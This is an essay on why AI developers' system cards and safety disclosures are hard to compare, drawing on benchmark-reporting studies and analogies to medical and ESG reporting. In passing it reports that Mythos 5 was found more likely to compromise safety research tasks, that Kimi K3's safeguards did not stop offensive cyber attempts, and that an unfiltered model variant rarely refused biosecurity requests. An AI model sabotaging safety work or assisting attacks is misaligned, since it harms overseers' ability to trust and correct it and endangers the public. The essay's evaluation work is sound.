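# Why voluntary safety disclosures drift apart, and what has made disclosures comparable

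## What are these disclosures, and when can two be compared?

A safety disclosure is a report in which an organisation tells outsiders about the risks or effects of something it makes or does. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, publish one with most major releases. Sponsors of clinical trials enter their trials in public registries. Makers of medical devices must send evidence to a regulator before they can sell a device, and the public gets a summary of that evidence. Large companies in every industry report on their emissions, workforce and governance.

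People mostly read such disclosures to choose between options, such as two models, treatments or investments. Comparing two reports helps only if the differences between them reflect differences between the things they describe. But two honest reports can differ just as easily because their authors measured different things, used different methods, or chose to reveal different amounts.

### System cards and safety frameworks

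A system card is a developer's public report on what a released AI model can do, which safety tests the developer ran, and which safeguards are in place. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, while Google prefers the term "model card" and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose.

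The developer writes the card and mostly decides what goes into it, though laws in California and the European Union have begun to require some of its contents. Customers, rival developers, safety researchers, journalists and regulators read it. A few outsiders read very closely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, goes through Anthropic's cards section by section. By November 2026 he had reviewed so many that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concentrated on what was new.

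These are long documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, has more than 200 pages. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and had outside evaluators run others.

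Besides the card, a developer has a safety framework, its standing policy on which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts and what it then does. Anthropic's main one is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. The developer sets a threshold in advance, tests a new model for evidence of whether it crosses that threshold, then makes a judgement and applies the matching safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's terms, this meant that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new weaknesses in a wide range of strongly defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no human directing it along the way. OpenAI's own policy then required it to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)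 followed two days later, with a chapter on the framework's risk categories and others on health, hallucinations, alignment and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report on all its models at a given date. Each of its system cards then describes how the new model changes the assessment in the latest risk report. So anyone comparing Anthropic's view of a risk with OpenAI's has to first decide which documents to use.

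### From two pages to two hundred

The system card descends from the much shorter model card, which a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed in a paper posted in October 2018 and presented at a conference the following January. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one to two pages. It suggested nine sections: basic details of the model, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. It included two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

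Their chief worry was that a good average result can hide serious failures. Face recognition systems, for example, made disproportionate errors on people with darker skin, and nobody outside the developers knew until the systems were in use. So Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to break results down by group, and by combinations such as age and sex. They also wanted potential users to be able to compare models before choosing one, once cards became standard.

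But the proposal left the contents to the developer. Its suggested sections were not exhaustive, and developers could tailor them to the model and the audience. They did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques, and could give minimal information about the training data when details were impossible to provide. This flexibility made sense for a proposal that relied on volunteers, but it meant that the format encouraged comparison without guaranteeing that disclosures would be comparable.

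In February 2022, Meta published a prototype disclosure that covered a whole AI system rather than a single model. *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explained that a model card was not enough because a product usually combines several models with other software and human decisions, and because the same model can do different jobs. An image classifier might flag harmful content in one system and help recommend posts in another. The pilot card, written for both experts and ordinary users, described how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta also noted that describing in detail how a system works can help people attack it, which remains a problem for system cards.

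OpenAI used the form to focus on dangerous capabilities. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and also covers safeguards around the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. More than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 for the card. OpenAI described both an early version with few mitigations and the launched version, so that readers could see what the safeguards changed. It said the card was not comprehensive and left image capabilities out of scope. (OpenAI had already published a card for DALL·E 2, an image generator, which its later *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to.) By November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) had become a set of web pages with its own change log.

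The growth in disclosures did not bring a common template. Developers often test different things (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026, *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*), and even when they share a benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings.

### Three older kinds of disclosure

A clinical trial registry entry is a public record of one medical study. The trial's sponsor, typically a drug company, university or hospital, fills in a form on a site such as ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine runs. At about the time the trial begins, the sponsor records the plan: the treatment, the condition, the number of participants, and the primary outcome, which is the main measurement the trial will use to judge the treatment, and when the researchers will take it. After the trial, the sponsor can add the results, and readers can compare them with the plan. Patients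 looking for a trial, doctors, journal editors, and researchers who pool many trials into one estimate all use the entries. The registry sets the form, following national law and a minimum list of items from the World Health Organization, so the sponsor has little say over the headings.

A medical device submission is a file of evidence that a manufacturer sends to a regulator for permission to sell. In the most common American route, the 510(k), the manufacturer argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Statutes, regulations and guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determine what the file must contain. FDA reviewers read the file and can ask for more, while doctors, patients and competitors generally get a much shorter public summary. In a 510(k), the manufacturer usually writes that summary. For the riskiest devices, the FDA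 publishes a summary of the safety and effectiveness data behind its decision.

A sustainability report, or ESG report (for environmental, social and governance), is a company's own account of matters such as its greenhouse gas emissions, workplace injuries and board oversight, usually written once a year for investors, lenders, rating agencies, customers and campaigners. For most of the history of these reports, companies also chose what to include, often picking from voluntary standards such as those of the Global Reporting Initiative. Some governments now prescribe a standard. Of the older documents, the sustainability report is closest in origin to the system card, because companies could at first publish, shape or skip either one as they liked.

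### Comparable, complete, accurate

The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting*, which sets out the ideas behind the international accounting standards, defines comparability as the quality that lets readers see and understand how items are alike and how they differ. Comparability requires at least two items, so a report cannot be comparable on its own. In practice, two safety disclosures are comparable when they cover the same thing and measure it the same way, so that a difference between the reports reflects a difference in what they describe.

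In AI testing, "the same way" has to include elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and other methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance. Elicitation can change a score substantially. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version of its model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals tended to lower the results. A developer that tested only the finished model would be measuring something different, even with identical questions.

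Disclosures can be comparable without using identical methods. The IFRS Foundation writes that "Comparability is not uniformity" and explains that "like things must look alike and different things must look different". Accountants call using the same method everywhere consistency, which can help make disclosures comparable but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a rule required every developer to test hacking ability with one identical prompt. If the prompt worked well for one model and badly for another, the gap between their scores would partly reflect the prompt. A rule that gave each developer the same amount of time and computing power, and let it find its own best prompt, would be less uniform but might well allow a fairer comparison. However, the foundation also warns that permitting alternative methods for the same phenomenon diminishes comparability, so different methods are justified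 only when the things being measured differ.

Completeness means that every party that owes a report publishes everything due, including unfavourable results. Disclosures can be incomplete because a developer leaves out a test that went badly or publishes nothing. What is due often depends on materiality, which is whether a matter is important enough that the author must report it. The IFRS Foundation considers information material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. The foundation says its board cannot set a single numerical threshold because materiality depends on the company. The report's author therefore makes the initial judgement.

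A report is accurate if it correctly describes what its author did and found, even if the findings are uncertain. According to the IFRS Foundation, an estimate can be a faithful description if the author labels it as an estimate, explains its limits, and makes no mistake in choosing and applying the method. Much of the evidence in system cards consists of estimates. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts how much its model would help with a weapons scenario, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and another gave it zero out of four. Anthropic published the individual ratings, which describe the result more accurately than an average alone would.

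A disclosure can easily have some of these three properties without the others. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, each release a model. Each company has run two tests of 100 tasks, one on hacking and one on biology, and is supposed to publish both results. With one attempt per task, Alder's model solves 20 hacking tasks and Birch's solves 30. On the biology test, the true scores are 60 for Alder's model and 50 for Birch's.

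Suppose both companies publish only the hacking test, with one attempt per task, and both use the same faulty grading program, which marks five failed tasks as passed for each model. The reports show scores of 25 and 35. They are incomplete because they omit the biology results, and inaccurate because both scores are five too high. They are still comparable, because the error is the same for both models and so doesn't change the ten-point difference between them.

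Now suppose Alder publishes only its hacking score of 20, and Birch publishes only its biology score of 50. Both scores are correct, but each company has withheld half of what it was supposed to disclose, so readers have no scores they can compare.

Suppose instead that Alder and Birch both publish both tests, but each biology score has a misprint. On hacking, Alder again counts one attempt, while Birch counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If Birch's model has a 30% chance of solving each task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving a task at least once in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The published hacking scores are then 20% and 97%, but counting one attempt for both would give 20% and 30%. Both reports include everything due, but they are neither accurate nor comparable. Even without the misprints, and with Birch's method explained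 in a footnote, the hacking scores would mislead anyone who put them in one table.

### Four tools and four questions

Rule-makers and outside bodies can act on a disclosure in several ways. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, argued for combining two of them: requiring companies to publish information under clear standards, and independently verifying their claims.

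A compulsory field is an item that a rule or form requires every reporter to complete in a set format, such as the box for a trial's primary outcome. The suggested sections of the original model card are not compulsory, since a developer could drop or reshape any of them. A compulsory field can make Alder and Birch both state their number of attempts, but it can't alone ensure that the numbers are true.

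In an audit, someone other than a disclosure's author checks it against the underlying evidence. In sustainability reporting, this is usually called assurance. The IFRS Foundation distinguishes direct verification, such as counting cash, from indirect verification, such as checking the inputs to a calculation and redoing it. For AI, direct verification would mean rerunning a test, and indirect verification would mean regrading the developer's records of the original run. System cards often mention external testing, which differs from an audit because an outside tester produces a new result about the model, while an auditor checks whether the developer's report matches the evidence, including results left out of the report.

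In a public scorecard, an outside body publishes ratings or rankings of reporting organizations against one set of criteria. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, a page from the research centre's 2024 scorecard, scores each item 1 or 0 and gives reasons. OpenAI scored 1 for describing how it curated GPT-4's training data, but 0 for describing how it augmented that data. This type of scorecard rates openness, so a developer with a riskier model can outscore one with a safer model by disclosing more.

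Enforcement means detecting missing or false disclosures and imposing a consequence on the party responsible. A large fine has little effect if nobody looks for missing reports, and a public list of missing reports is not enforcement if nothing happens to the companies on it.

Disclosure systems differ in who sets the content, who checks it, who can see it, and what happens if something is left out. These features can vary independently. A regulator may examine a device file thoroughly while the public sees only the summary, and a sustainability report may be public but unchecked. For the GPT-4 card in 2023, OpenAI set the content. Outside experts tested the model, but no rule required anyone to check the card against the evidence. Anyone could read the card, and no AI law penalized omissions.

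## How much do frontier AI companies' system cards differ?

Chemical and biological misuse is a good risk for comparing system cards. Several leading developers test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and some use tests with the same names. Researchers have also listed what a reader needs to know about each test, which makes it possible to count what developers leave out.

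### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist of 28 items in six categories after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society groups and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method, but not other kinds of test, such as trials that measure how much a model helps a human volunteer.

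- Threat relevance (three items): which danger the test bears on, what results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
- Test construction and grading (nine items): the number of questions, their format, and how someone wrote and checked the marking criteria. If people marked the answers, readers should learn who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed. If an AI model did, readers should learn which model, how it worked and whether anyone compared its marks with another grader's.
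- Elicitation (three items): the exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and a detailed account of the elicitation itself.
- Performance (three items): summary statistics such as the mean, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under other test conditions.
- Baselines (five items): who the human participants were, how they scored and how testers got their best work from them. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.
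- Interpretation (five items): the overall conclusion, the results that would have overturned it, a forecast for upcoming models, the time that staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

At most 23 of the 28 items apply to any one test. For example, the three items on AI markers don't apply to a test with human markers, and the two items on lacking a human baseline don't apply to a test that has one.

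STREAM rates only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough description of a bad benchmark. It also lets developers leave out details that might help an attacker. They can show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report instead.

### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report satisfied each item fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

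Google's report did worst, at least partly satisfying 5 of the 19 applicable items on its best-documented tests. Anthropic's best score was 11 of 23. OpenAI's report scored 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk, so a reader could learn much more about the first test than the second.

The companies often left out different things. Combining the best treatment of each item from the three reports would have covered 16 of 23 items at least partly, including eight fully. So for most items that some companies omitted, at least one other company had already found a way to publish the information at least partly.

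No report satisfied the other seven items even partly. Reed and colleagues highlighted three of these. None of the companies printed an example question, an omission that matters most for private tests. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on 33 private questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these asked for simple facts or complicated planning. None gave full details of elicitation, so readers couldn't judge whether a low score meant the model was weak or had been poorly tested. None stated concretely what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the model, although Anthropic did publish thresholds for its individual tests.

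These results are a fairly generous baseline for spring 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose companies that already disclosed a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, covered seven companies in its July table, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The table rated Anthropic's chemical and biological reporting as highly detailed and Google DeepMind's as moderately detailed. The entry for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, was "None".

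But the companies could not have followed STREAM, which came out after their reports. All three researchers had helped write the checklist, and they accept that other people could reasonably apply it differently. I trust the large gaps, such as 5 of 19 against 11 of 23, more than the small ones.

### One test name, two tests

All three reports included a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed. In the test, a model has to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Reed and colleagues found that the companies reported different facts about the test.

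| What the report gave for the virology test | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Pick one correct answer | Pick all correct answers | Pick one correct answer |
| Human expert score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence interval | No | No | Yes |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full elicitation details | No | No | No |

The answer format matters most for comparison. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version of the virology test, so o3 seemed no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version, which requires identifying every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

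An invented question shows how the easier format can hide such a difference. Suppose three of the question's five options are correct, and the weaker model can reliably identify only one of them while the stronger model can identify all three. Both get the mark if they have to pick a single answer, but only the stronger model does if they have to pick the full set. A blind guess is also less likely to succeed in the harder format. It succeeds 20% of the time when only one of five options is correct, but about 3% of the time when it has to match the right set out of 31 possible sets.

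The format may not explain the whole drop from 59% to 44%, because OpenAI used an early variant of the test with a slightly different set of questions. But SecureBio tested o3 and o1 under the same condition, so their scores, which are nine points apart, can be compared fairly.

o3 scores 59% in OpenAI's report and 44% on the harder version of the test. A reader who compared that 59% with a rival model's 44% on the harder version would probably conclude that o3 was 15 points ahead, even though the two models had the same score on the harder version. Anyone who compared Anthropic's 2025 virology score with OpenAI's or Google's risked making this mistake.

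Even careful researchers can struggle to match test versions. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with human expert scores added, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three more. However, the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini the easier one, a difference acknowledged in a note under the chart, so that comparison favors the model.

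OpenAI disclosed the format in its report, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards. OpenAI also clearly explained its switch from multiple-choice to open-ended questions on another benchmark.

### System cards in 2026

More recent cards contain many more tests, but companies organise the evidence differently. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, from November 2026, groups its biological and chemical tests by the threshold they inform, with separate sections for "High" and "Critical" capability, which partly answers STREAM's question about what each test is for. Google DeepMind publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the approach to evaluation. xAI puts its results in one document, the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which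 has sections on malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities.

| Developer and card | Where the chemical and biological evidence is | Tests and methods | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | In the card, as an update to a periodic risk report | Several biology scores come from a version without refusal training; experts' ratings appear individually | In the summary, with a statement of uncertainty |
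| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | In the card, sorted by threshold | One new test uses 21 unpublished experimental results | "High" for both models |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Summary in the card, full results in separate safety reports | Evaluation approach is in the Gemini 3 Pro card | Summary in the card |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | In the card, under dual-use capabilities | Method and results for each risk | With each risk's results |

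The companies also use different risk categories. OpenAI assesses biological and chemical capabilities together, while xAI and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) use the wider category CBRN, which adds radiological and nuclear risks. Google and xAI also have a category for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's card has three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported a "High" rating for both GPT-6.2 models. Because the categories differ, that rating has no exact counterpart in Google's or xAI's documents.

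Developers are also adding tests that nobody else can run. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out several that were new to him. For one, Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics and asked the model to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. Using unpublished results is sensible because the model can't have seen them during training. But the test is internal to OpenAI, so no rival can publish a comparable score, and 21 results are few for detecting a small difference between models.

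Anthropic was still using the virology test in June 2026, for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists a test called "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", which suggests that OpenAI has moved to the harder format. If so, the two companies' scores may be closer to comparable than they were in 2025, even though the companies now use different names for the test.

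Results can depend as much on the version of the model as on the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one model with different safeguards. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one biosecurity benchmark. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full public safeguards had refused throughout. A refusal rate reported only for "GPT-6.2 Astra" could therefore have been accurate at either a low figure or 100%, depending on the variant tested.

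Developers can give exact settings when they want to. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI's card for its model of the same name, lists the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the software around the model for its capability benchmarks. But on one coding benchmark, Moonshot ran Kimi K3 with its own software, took one rival's score from that rival's blog and took the other rivals' scores from a public leaderboard. Readers can see that the scores come from different set-ups, but they can't correct for the differences.

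Even when a company fully discloses its settings, outsiders may be unable to check a result. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these relied on internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers couldn't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, which is when test answers leak into a model's training data. But it had stopped disclosing some contamination details it used to give.

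Simula's reviewers also looked at emphasis, which reviewers can easily miss with a checklist. Anthropic's card included a finding from the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The reviewers thought Anthropic had placed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. They noted comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Under STREAM's standards, a result reported in full on a late page counts the same as one in the summary, but many readers will see only the summary.

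### Do the same gaps appear elsewhere?

Several groups have surveyed documentation for hundreds or thousands of models, because close readings of a few cards can't show how typical those cards are. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documents for five frontier models and 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, and even licence information appeared under eight.

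Mamirov and colleagues then had three AI models score the documentation of 50 models for completeness. Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft each reached about 80%, whereas Anthropic's best result in Reed and colleagues' study was 11 items out of 23. The scores differ because Mamirov and colleagues checked whether a company provided substantive information on a topic such as cyber risk, while STREAM requires particular facts about every test. A card can cover nearly every topic and still omit what readers need to compare its scores with another company's.

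Developers' habits seem to explain much of the variation between cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had safety-specific fields. Models from Meta and Google mentioned more safety topics than models from Alibaba's Qwen team. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, so wide use doesn't seem to have pushed developers to disclose more. However, the study counted safety keywords, and a vague disclaimer can contain as many keywords as a real test result.

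In the largest count, *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built a database of about 102,000 individual scores for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked whether each score came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length and the "temperature", which controls how random the model's answers are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the scores. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

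These figures probably overstate what developers withhold. Ghosh and colleagues gathered their data from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so a setting that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card may be missing from the database. Most of the results also measure general ability rather than safety.

The researchers also found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party, which leaves readers with nothing to check it against. Different organisations had reported the same measurement in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation between runs, and benchmarks with several testers may not be typical. Even so, naming the model and the benchmark is clearly not enough to determine a score.

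Documentation is thinner still for AI agents, which use a model to browse the web, write software or carry out office tasks. The AI Agent Index gathered public information on 30 leading agents up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from outside testing for 23. Browser agents, which act with little supervision, lacked 64% of the safety information the researchers looked for, compared with 43% for chat products.

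Many of these developers rely on the system card for the underlying model. Even an excellent card can't describe how the model behaves once another company has given it a browser, a memory and a user's passwords. Leon Staufer, who led the study, argues that much of the behaviour that matters for safety comes from these additions.

### Late and missing cards

A system card published weeks after a model's release can't help people who choose the model at launch. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, the company had promised to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson had told the magazine a week before the report that the card was "forthcoming". Google then published a short card, which an AI governance expert called meagre. The version that Reed and colleagues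 scored is dated 27 June and was still the weakest of the three cards they scored.

Fortune found that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Companies share no definition of a frontier model, so each can decide which of its releases need a report.

Updates raise the same problem. In February 2026, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher recounts that the campaign group she works for, which tracks such promises, asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. Google replied that Deep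 Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later added that it had run further safety tests before launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google's statements don't confirm that, but they do show that readers had no published results for the extra tests.

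Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised details of its training and evaluation in a later technical report, according to SemiAnalysis. The British and American government AI institutes tested the model's hacking ability for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations, as TechInformed reported after Moonshot had released the weights and the technical report. The institutes could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how they had to host it, so its score in their comparison had a wider margin of error.

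### When should cards differ?

Some differences between cards are reasonable because the products differ. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead of writing a complete new card. An addendum can spare readers a lot of repetition when the new model is closely related to one the company has already tested. It works only if the earlier results still apply to the new model, which was the point in dispute over Deep Think.

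System cards also need to treat safeguards differently for different products. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has heavier safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. The two share an underlying model, so a test of what it knows applies to both, but a test of what it refuses to do may apply to only one. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, and the developer can't recall the weights. Results without safeguards therefore matter more for Kimi K3 than for a model that people can use only through its developer's servers.

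Developers can also have legitimate reasons to withhold details. A detailed biological test question might help an attacker, and any published question might end up in the next model's training data, which would spoil the test. Detailed elicitation methods may have commercial value. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish one example question with the sensitive parts redacted, as OpenAI did in 2024, and let an independent body confirm that the elicitation followed good practice.

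Much of what the 2025 reports lacked does not need to be kept secret. An attacker would probably not benefit from knowing how many questions a test had, how wide the margin of error was or how human experts scored. Some of these facts were already in the published papers that introduced the benchmarks, so developers could easily have copied them into their reports.

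## Do a company's own disclosures stay comparable over time?

Companies often change the tests, settings and headings in their reports, even though keeping them the same should make one company's successive reports easier to compare than reports from rivals. Simula's comparison of Anthropic's cards, for instance, found that the company had stopped giving some details about contamination.

Two larger studies measure this kind of drift, one in what developers report about their models' social impact and the other in how they revise their safety frameworks. Neither tracks tests for catastrophic risk from one card to the next, so the evidence on those tests still comes mostly from individual cases.

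### Reporting on social impact

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers published with model releases from 2018 to the third quarter of 2025, and 248 later sources, mostly third-party research papers and leaderboards. They looked at seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They left out subjects such as biosecurity, so their results don't apply to the chemical and biological tests that STREAM covers.

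Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

- 0: nothing, or only a generic reference.
- 1: a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias.
- 2: a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with too little about the method.
- 3: a result with enough detail for readers to understand how the developer got it.

For environmental and financial costs, developers could also get a 1 for giving technical details, such as chip type and running time, that would let a reader estimate the cost. Like STREAM, the scale measures how fully a test is reported, not how good the test is. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item separately, they gave it the same score 85% of the time.

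Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison puts developers at a disadvantage because a developer that reported nothing on a subject got a 0, while an outsider who never studied it isn't in the data. Reuel and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed outside papers, and reviewers usually expect authors to describe their methods.

The 0.77 seems to include reports that developers published later, because the release-time reports alone average about 0.56. In the release-time reports, developers scored 0 on about two-thirds of the subjects. Where they reported something, their average works out to about 1.7 from the published figures. That is still well below 2.64, but much of the gap comes from subjects on which developers reported nothing, rather than from thin descriptions.

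The gap held in six of the seven subjects after the researchers controlled for year, type of organisation and whether the model's weights were open. They found no outside evaluations of the seventh, the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders can't find out what a developer paid the people who labelled its data, whereas they can test a model for bias themselves.

Developers' reporting also became less detailed over time, as these averages for selected quarters show.

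| Quarter of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, third | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 2023, third | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2024, third | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 2025, second | 22 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2025, third | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Different developers released models in different quarters, so the average could fall just because companies that disclose less entered the market. Comparisons within one company are better evidence of drift. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic.

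The overall average more than doubled in the third quarter of 2025, mainly because reporting on bias and sensitive content improved. Environmental reporting kept falling. With only 11 models in that quarter, one report that scored 3 instead of 0 would raise a subject's average by 0.27, so I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the recovery yet.

Some results also appear long after release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 came out about a year and a half after the model did. Environmental information on Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large took between six months and a year and a half to appear. Anyone who compares a new model's launch report with everything now public about an older model may therefore see a decline in openness that is partly due to timing.

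To find out why reporting had declined, the researchers interviewed ten people: five at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two in academia and one at a civil society group. One company employee said bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing to avoid looking bad. The first employee said companies often ran such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

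Other interviewees described practical obstacles. A data centre's emissions depend on its location, and some computing providers won't even give its zip code. One academic said there were no good tests for bias because bias depends so much on context, while toxic output fits easily into the way companies already manage risk. That may be why sensitive content got the most consistent coverage.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and showed them charts of the trends before asking for reasons. The practical obstacles also can't fully explain the fall in environmental reporting, since several developers had reported environmental information a few years earlier.

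### Counting silent revisions

Safety frameworks define the terms used in system cards. If a developer changes what counts as "High" biological capability, the same word can describe different findings in two of its cards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. The paper cautions that a company can simplify its public text without changing what it does internally. But without changelogs, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has learned something or relaxed its commitments.

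In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, when it applies, who is involved, how binding it is, what the company will disclose or what follows from a test result. This definition is broader than the one accountants use, because a change counts even if it could not influence readers' decisions.

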